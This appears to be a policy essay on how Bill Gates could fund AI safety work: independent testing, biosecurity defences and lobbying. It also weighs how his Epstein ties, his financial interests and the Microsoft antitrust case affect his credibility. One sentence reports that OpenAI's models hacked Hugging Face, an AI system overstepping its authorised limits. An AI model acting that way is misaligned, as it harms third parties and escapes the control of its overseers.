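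The last reason is the best argument for a gift from Gates. More than half the money expected in 2026 comes from one funder, Coefficient, so a group it turns down has few other places to go, and a group that depends on it may hesitate to criticise it. A second large funder could back work that Coefficient has misjudged. Giving the money to Coefficient to distribute would solve Gates's staffing problem fastest, but it would lose some of this benefit.

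More donors may soon fund AI safety. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimates, according to the technology site TNW, that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees hold about $370 billion in philanthropic assets. They would give away $37 billion a year at a rate of 10%, or $18.5 billion at 5%, which is roughly the minimum for most American private foundations. Only part would go to AI safety, but even a tenth of the lower figure would double the field's funding.

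TNW also warned that this money would tie the budget for independent scrutiny of AI companies to those companies' valuations. Donors who hold shares in a company also have a reason to avoid paying for research that could hurt it. Coefficient takes this conflict of interest seriously enough that it normally gives its stakes in AI companies to a malaria charity, according to Manifund. Gates has financial ties to the industry too, but little of his fortune depends on OpenAI or Anthropic alone.

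Gates's money would probably do the most good in the next year or two. The head of AI safety grantmaking at Coefficient Giving argues in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* that organisations need time to hire and plan, so money now is worth more than money in two years.

### What should he pay for?

Independent testing looks like the best use of his money. Six companies promised under the White House accord to hire auditors. Gates could offer to pay those auditors through a fund that assigns them to companies, the way Gujarat's regulator assigned pollution auditors.

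Another, cheaper option is to add to a prize of $5 million to $20 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund has announced for AI companies that begin inspecting one another under independent supervision. Manifund reports that Jaan Tallinn, the Skype co-founder who has paid for most of the fund's grants, will give at least $5 million, plus another $5 million if other donors put in twice as much. If that is right, $10 million from Gates would raise the prize to its maximum. Because that sum is trivial to companies of this size, persuading two rivals to inspect each other would be harder than funding the prize, and Gates is unusually well placed to try.

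A donor can keep outside investigators ready, but everyone in this field is limited by access, which only the company or a government can give. When OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI brought in Redwood Research as one of two main outside groups (Smith, 2026, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*). Coefficient Giving had helped Redwood get started, and without years of grants Redwood might not have been available. But OpenAI still decided whether to bring it in.

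**Technical research** already has more generous backers. Coefficient committed $160 million to Resolution, a new alignment group led by Geoffrey Irving, and more than $70 million over two years to Redwood. It took 12 days from the first conversation to approve $10 million for an institute to draw leading mathematicians into AI safety. A strong researcher with a good plan can evidently find money quickly. But researchers outside the companies still lack access to the most advanced models and enough computing power to study them. Gates could pay for the computing power, but he would again have to ask the companies for the models.

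**Defences against engineered disease** suit him much better. Coefficient's biosecurity grants grew from $30 million in 2024 to more than $150 million in roughly the first eight months of 2026, so another $100 million from Gates would still make a big difference. OpenAI put only $1 million into grants for monitoring AI's use in biological weapons, according to Scientific American. The Gates Foundation already has staff who know how to develop vaccines and track outbreaks.

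Such defences also work no matter who made the pathogen or which AI model helped. Better air filters, stockpiled masks and faster vaccines would protect people from a terrorist using a Chinese open-weight model, which no American law could do. These defences need little cooperation from AI companies. Their main drawback is speed, since a pathogen can spread around the world in weeks and a new vaccine takes months even when everything goes well.

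**Public campaigning** is harder to judge. Advertisements that merely worry voters would add little, because most are already uneasy about AI. A campaign would have to persuade them to base their votes on the testing of frontier models, and money alone may not be enough.

### Who could pay for lobbying?

US law allows private foundations to lobby but taxes the spending so heavily that they avoid it. Under section 4945 of the tax code, a foundation that spends $10 million on lobbying owes a 20% tax, or $2 million. If it doesn't correct the violation, for instance by recovering what money it can, it owes another $10 million. Managers who knowingly approve the spending can owe tax personally.

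Lobbying includes telling legislators to support a specific proposal, even if nobody has introduced it as a bill, and urging the public to contact them about it. Gates published the letter containing his seven steps for Congress under his own name on his own website. If the foundation had paid for the letter, it might well have owed the tax.

The rule leaves the foundation considerable freedom:

- It can publish balanced research on how to regulate AI, even if the research reaches a conclusion about a bill.
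- It can advise a congressional committee that asks for help in writing.
- It can give general support to a public charity that does some lobbying, as long as it doesn't earmark the money for that purpose.
- It can try to influence regulators, because the rule covers legislation and not administrative decisions.

The foundation can also pay for efforts to persuade chief executives, because asking a company to admit auditors is not lobbying for legislation. So it could fund much of the private campaign that Axios described, but not a drive to pass the MONITOR Act.

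Gates would need personal money or a separate organisation for that. A 501(c)(4) group, named after its section of the tax code, can lobby without limit, though its donors get no charitable deduction. In 2019 he and Melinda French Gates, then his wife, set up one such group, the Gates Policy Initiative, to lobby on health, education and poverty.

Lobbying is cheap by Gates's standards. Meta, one of the biggest corporate spenders in Washington, reported about $24 million of federal lobbying in 2024. Gates has promised 99% of his fortune to the foundation, and he could match Meta's 2024 spending for four years with less than a tenth of the remaining 1%.

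### What came of his pandemic warning?

In a 2015 TED talk, after the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, Gates warned that the world wasn't ready for a faster-spreading disease. He called for stronger health systems, a reserve of trained medical workers, practice exercises and more research. He then paid for research and institutions and tried to persuade political leaders, much as he could do on AI.

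The research went better. In January 2017 his foundation helped launch the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which develops vaccines against diseases that companies have little commercial reason to tackle. The foundation put in $100 million over five years, alongside the Wellcome Trust and several governments. In 2018 CEPI backed work at Oxford University on a vaccine against MERS, a coronavirus. Two years later the Oxford team used the same technology to make its Covid vaccine with AstraZeneca.

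The health analytics company Airfinity estimated that this vaccine saved about 6.3 million lives in its first year of use. Gates deserves only a small part of the credit, because the Oxford scientists had started developing the technology before CEPI existed and the British government paid for much of the later work. But even a small part of 6.3 million lives is a remarkable return on $100 million.

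Persuasion achieved much less. Gates told the *Wall Street Journal* in 2020 that he had brought up the risk of a pandemic with Trump when they first met, in December 2016. In 2018 the White House dissolved its separate office for global health security. Gates also told the newspaper that he wished he had done more to publicize the danger.

In those years his foundation also helped fund the Global Health Security Index, whose record should worry anyone who wants to pay for AI testing. The index scored countries on their readiness for an epidemic, and in October 2019 it ranked the United States first. Jorge Ledesma and colleagues found in 2023 that countries with higher scores tended to have fewer excess deaths from Covid, after adjusting for their age structure. But the United States did badly in the pandemic. Its ranking was misleading partly because the index couldn't predict how politicians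 would use the country's laboratories and hospitals. An AI company could similarly score well on its procedures and ignore them under pressure.

Critics also found that Gates's organisations had gained considerable power with little oversight. *How Bill Gates and partners used their clout to control the global Covid response* (2022), an investigation by Politico and the German newspaper Welt, examined the Gates Foundation, Wellcome, CEPI and the vaccine alliance Gavi. CEPI and Gavi helped run Covax, a programme to share vaccines with poorer countries. Covax aimed to deliver two billion doses by the end of 2021 but delivered less than half of that, largely because rich countries had bought up the early supply.

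CEPI still exists and is trying to cut the time needed to develop a new vaccine to 100 days. In 2022 Gates proposed a permanent global team of about 3,000 outbreak experts, costing roughly $1 billion a year, but it has not been created.

### What came of his climate campaign?

Gates launched Breakthrough Energy in 2015 and later built up its venture fund, which invests in clean technologies that ordinary investors consider too slow or risky. Breakthrough Energy also employed policy specialists and had an arm that could lobby, which his foundation couldn't do.

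His best-known political success came in 2022. Joe Manchin, a Democratic senator from West Virginia, had the deciding vote on President Biden's climate bill, the Inflation Reduction Act, and kept backing away from it. *Bill Gates and the Secret Push to Save Biden's Climate Bill* (2022), by Akshat Rathi and Jennifer Dlouhy of Bloomberg, described how Gates had built a relationship with Manchin since 2019, met him at a conference in July 2022 and kept talking to him by phone afterward. The bill, with an estimated $369 billion for energy and climate, passed the Senate 51 to 50.

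Gates was one of several people trying to persuade Manchin. The economist Larry Summers reassured the senator about inflation, and the Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, negotiated the deal. Much of the account of Gates's role came from Gates himself. It is reasonable to believe he helped, but nobody can show the bill would have failed without him.

The episode supports his reported belief that he can reach people other campaigners can't, but it is a less encouraging guide to passing an AI law. In 2022 the president wanted to sign the bill, and Democrats used a budget procedure that needs only a simple majority, so winning over one senator was enough. Senate rules largely restrict that procedure to taxes and spending. A token tax might qualify, but mandatory safety evaluations almost certainly wouldn't, and would normally need 60 votes.

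In July 2025 Trump signed a budget act that undid much of the law. It ended the tax credits for electric cars and sharply shortened those for wind and solar power, though it kept support for nuclear and geothermal energy. Breakthrough Energy had already cut most of its policy staff that March, but its venture fund continued to invest.

In both campaigns, what Gates paid for directly has outlasted much of what he persuaded politicians to do. That favours endowing a testing institute over running a large advertising campaign. In August, Fortune (2026) reported that his foundation would give $540 million over ten years to an institute at the University of Washington that produces health data for governments and researchers. A gift of about that size and length would suit an AI testing group, since $54 million a year would pay for one that is one and a half times the size Redwood is about to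 reach. Before committing the money, Gates could ask the chief executives he knows to guarantee the group access to their unreleased models.

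## Does Gates's own record weaken his case?

Gates's record gives people good reason to check what he tells them, but outsiders can check most of his claims about AI without relying on his word. His record hurts his ability to persuade more than it weakens his case, probably most of all among Republicans, whose votes he needs to pass a law.

Gates conceded that he might be a flawed messenger because of his vast wealth and his history as Microsoft's aggressive chief executive, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer.

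### The meetings with Epstein

Gates met Jeffrey Epstein several times between 2011 and 2014, after Epstein had pleaded guilty in Florida in 2008 to procuring a minor for prostitution. A critic can fairly argue that these meetings show poor judgement about people, and that Gates now wants the public to trust his judgement about executives he talks to in private.

The subject came back early in 2026, when the US Justice Department released documents that named Gates several times. On 19 February he pulled out of India's AI Impact Summit hours before his keynote speech, though the Gates Foundation had confirmed only days earlier that he would attend. The foundation said he withdrew "to ensure the focus remains on the AI summit's key priorities" (Nolan, 2026).

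On 10 June, Gates voluntarily gave the House Oversight Committee a closed-door interview of nearly six hours. The committee published the transcript 13 days later. In his opening statement, he called meeting Epstein a "grave error in judgment" but said he had never witnessed a crime or seen any sign that Epstein was still committing them (Fortune, 2026). He also testified that Epstein had tried to use Gates's extramarital affairs to pressure him into keeping up the relationship, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bill Gates says Epstein tried to use affairs as 'leverage'* (2026). FOX 13 reported in *Bill Gates testifies before congressional panel investigating Epstein* (2026) that federal prosecutors have not accused Gates of wrongdoing.

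Much of this is Gates's own account. But lying to Congress is a crime even in an interview like this one, and anyone can now compare the transcript with the released documents.

"I made mistakes," Gates told Axios in August. "I've changed." Fried (2026), in *Gates confronts the Epstein questions hanging over his AI push*, reported that he called his association with Epstein a "huge mistake" and said he had wanted to raise money for philanthropy. Gates compared the effect on his AI work with that of the Microsoft antitrust trial and his divorce, which had "somewhat reduced" his promotion of PCs and of African health.

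This answers the question about his motive better than the question about his judgement. Epstein's conviction was public when they met, and Gates testified that the meetings raised no money, according to The Online Citizen's *Bill Gates testifies on Epstein ties, says blackmail attempt failed* (2026). The comparison with his divorce also presents the matter as a distraction from his message, but many people will see it as a reason to doubt him.

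Olson reported that people who had spoken to Gates saw the AI campaign as an attempt to repair the damage, a "comeback tour." *Bill Gates Has a Plan to Save His Reputation* (Pinsker, 2026), published on the conservative site PJ Media two days after the August essay, made a similar charge and also accused him of aligning himself with China.

The timing makes the suspicion reasonable. Gates was still an optimist "with footnotes" in January, before the scandal revived, and AI safety is a popular cause. But a lot happened in AI over the same months, and by late September the heads of five leading companies had called for slower development, so Gates could have changed his mind without the scandal. He may well believe his warning and also hope that it will improve his reputation.

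### His financial interests

Gates still has money in the technology industry, still gives Microsoft some advice, and chairs a foundation that works with OpenAI and Anthropic. A cynic would add that calling AI astonishingly powerful is good advertising for it, and that strict rules could protect the companies rich enough to follow them.

Gates (2026) raised the possibility of bias himself in *L'era turbolenta dell'AI è arrivata. Le scelte che facciamo ora sono fondamentali*, the Italian version of his August essay. He acknowledged that he had gained enormously from the industry and kept financial ties to it, although he had diversified his investments considerably. He wrote that any profits would go to the Gates Foundation, and left readers to decide whether these interests biased his view.

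If he keeps that promise, he won't get richer from AI, but his foundation might. Its trust sold about 65% of its Microsoft shares in the third quarter of 2025 and still held roughly $4.8 billion worth at the end of September. It may have sold more since. A 10% rise in the share price would have added about $480 million, or 5% of the foundation's annual budget. That would buy many vaccines, so giving the profits away does not remove the conflict of interest. Gates could help readers judge it by publishing his AI investments and their values.

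Gates's financial interests gave him more reason to reassure people about AI than to frighten them. In July 2023, when Gates was arguing that the risks were manageable, Pringle (2023) reported in *Bill Gates likens the rise of A.I. to nuclear weapons* that Gates had worked with OpenAI since 2016 and had just helped to create another AI company worth more than $1 billion. A reader who distrusts Gates because of his investments should distrust his calm 2023 post more than his alarmed 2026 essay.

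### Are the industry's warnings a way to protect its business?

People have made this charge against AI companies for years. In 2023 Andrew Ng, who founded the Google Brain research team, said that some large technology companies were stirring up fear of extinction to avoid competing with open-source models. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means an industry shapes the rules for its own benefit.

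Gates consulted Dario Amodei, and later endorsed both his essay and the one that OpenAI's leaders published the same day. But people can agree and talk to each other without running a scheme. Amodei's warnings have also put him at odds with the Pentagon, the White House and much of the industry, as The Philadelphia Inquirer noted, which seems a poor way to protect a business. Researchers with no AI company to protect, such as Yoshua Bengio, have been giving similar warnings for years.

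It is more useful to ask who would gain from the rules Gates proposes:

| Proposal | Likely effect on the largest AI developers |
| --- | --- |
| Share safety evaluations before release | Small advantage, because they already run such tests |
| Ban powerful models with removable safeguards | Large advantage for companies that sell closed models |
| Fund government AI pilots and replace old code | More sales |
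| Tax tokens and robots | Fewer sales |
| Reserve some jobs for people | A smaller market |
| Restrict AI companions for children | Fewer young users and some extra costs |

The cost of evaluations depends on which models the law covers. If testing a model costs $10 million, that adds 1% to the cost of one that took $1 billion to train, but 50% to the cost of one that took $20 million. Gates wants to cover only the most advanced models, which would exempt most small companies at first. But as training gets cheaper, a threshold that Congress sets in 2027 could cover many small developers a few years later.

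Europe's privacy law shows that this can happen even when a law aims to restrain big companies. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), by Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg, found that a week after enforcement began in 2018, websites used about 15% fewer outside technology suppliers for European visitors. The sites were more likely to drop small suppliers, so concentration among suppliers rose by about 17%, and Google's share grew relative to its rivals'.

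The ban on models with removable safeguards gives critics their best evidence. It would remove free competitors to the models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell. Microsoft would also gain, since it sells closed models and owns a large stake in OpenAI. There is still a good safety case for applying the ban to the most capable models. But Gates should want independent evaluators to decide which models it covers, because a low threshold would benefit the companies that sell closed models.

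The rest of Gates's programme does not look like a plan to protect Microsoft. The token tax would raise the price of something Microsoft sells, and Human Reserved would put some of its potential customers out of reach. Gates also wants compulsory monitoring of any model, free or commercial, that can design new molecules, GeekWire reported. He dismissed the administration's voluntary testing arrangement, which the companies could accept fairly easily, as "so empty". Gizmodo's *Bill Gates Warns Humanity About AI* contrasted his essay with those of AI chief executives and concluded that it didn't read like a sales pitch.

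### The Microsoft ruling

In April 2000 a federal judge, Thomas Penfield Jackson, ruled that Microsoft had broken antitrust law to protect its monopoly in PC operating systems. Gates had been chief executive until that January. In 2001 an appeals court threw out Jackson's order to break up the company and criticised him for talking to reporters during the case, but it unanimously upheld the central finding that Microsoft had illegally maintained its monopoly.

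Microsoft wanted Apple to favour its web browser, Internet Explorer, over Netscape's, and Apple relied on Microsoft to keep making Office for the Mac. According to Jackson's findings, Gates called Apple's chief executive, Gil Amelio, to ask how they should announce that Microsoft was cancelling Mac Office. Apple made Internet Explorer its default browser in 1997, and Microsoft kept making Office for the Mac. So Gates knows how to put pressure on a chief executive, but he used Apple's reliance on Office to hurt a competitor, and he has much less to threaten AI companies with today.

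In videotaped testimony in 1998, Gates said he couldn't remember many of his own emails and argued about the meaning of ordinary words such as "concerned". That is a reason for caution in relying on his account of private conversations with executives.

Gates answers that he no longer runs a company and has spent decades working on inequality. He also thinks the "irony" that a lifelong lover of innovation is frightened may make the warning "even more poignant".

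The ruling is a quarter of a century old and concerned how Microsoft treated its rivals, so it is little evidence of whether Gates understands AI. His experience may even help him. In the 1990s Microsoft argued that government interference would damage innovation, much as opponents of AI regulation do now, so he should recognise when a company is using the argument to protect itself. He also hears things from the industry that most critics don't, and he told GeekWire that most people in it say, "if everybody else would slow down, maybe I would, too". If that is accurate, a go-between they trust could achieve more than an outsider would guess.

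### Does his record make him less likely to be right?

Gates's record hardly matters for most of his claims about AI. Where independent evidence exists, it is a much better guide than his character. Hong and colleagues ran their laboratory trial without his help, and his having met Epstein has no bearing on VulnCheck's count of software flaws.

Gates's record matters more where the public has only his word, as with his private talks with AI executives. He has an interest in seeming well connected because his campaign depends on it, so his accounts of those talks call for caution. So would any later claim that he changed an executive's mind.

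Nobody can check Gates's current forecasts yet, but his past forecasts about AI are a better guide to them than his conduct at Microsoft or his meetings with Epstein. OpenAI's model passed the biology exam much sooner than he expected, and he has since stopped treating loss of control as a distant problem. Both cases suggest that he has tended to underestimate how fast AI improves, though they don't show that he is good at predicting what it will do to jobs.

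### Does it make him less persuasive?

A messenger's reputation can strongly affect how persuasive a message is. In *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness* (1951), Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss gave Yale students identical articles under different names. They attributed one article, on whether anyone could yet build a nuclear-powered submarine, to either the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer or the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. Across four topics, a net 23% of students moved towards the article's view when they trusted the source, compared with about 7% when they distrusted it.

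Four weeks later the difference had disappeared, apparently because students remembered the argument better than its source. Gates probably can't rely on this. Tarcan Kumkale and Dolores Albarracín (2004) reviewed later experiments and found that the delayed effect was more likely when people learned of a reason for distrust after hearing the message, but most people already have an opinion of Gates before he talks about AI.

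Another experiment is more encouraging for Gates. In *On Increasing the Persuasiveness of a Low Prestige Communicator* (1966), Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams attributed arguments about the powers of the courts to either a criminal or a prosecutor. The criminal was unpersuasive when he argued for weaker courts, but at least as persuasive as the prosecutor when he argued against his own interest for stronger ones. Gates should therefore be most persuasive when he supports proposals that would plainly cost Microsoft money, and least persuasive when he supports a ban that would help it.

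These were small experiments on strangers, and Gates has been famous for 40 years. Many Americans distrusted him before the latest Epstein documents came out. In a YouGov poll for Yahoo News in May 2020, 44% of Republicans and 19% of Democrats believed the false story that he planned to use Covid vaccines to implant microchips in people. The poll is too old to measure the effect of the documents, but it suggests that distrust of him is greatest in the party he most needs to win over. A Republican senator might be willing to vote for mandatory testing but not to appear beside Gates.

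His standing has also suffered within his own foundation. In February, Angelo (2026) described the staff's unease about his connection to Epstein in *As Gates’ Epstein connection unnerves staff, his foundation looks for a way*. In August, when GeekWire asked whether he had taken his proposals to the Trump administration, he sounded bemused and suggested that the interviewer tell him whom to approach.

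Gates still has access to the press, and gave long interviews to the *New York Times*, NBC and Axios between August and December. Chief executives may also care less about his reputation than voters do, since a private phone call with him would not hurt their public standing. To win Republican votes, he would probably do better to let others, such as former national security officials or the heads of hospitals and power companies, make the public case. He could still help them with money and advice, but he should disclose it. If reporters discovered that he had secretly paid for a campaign, they would confirm his critics' suspicions.
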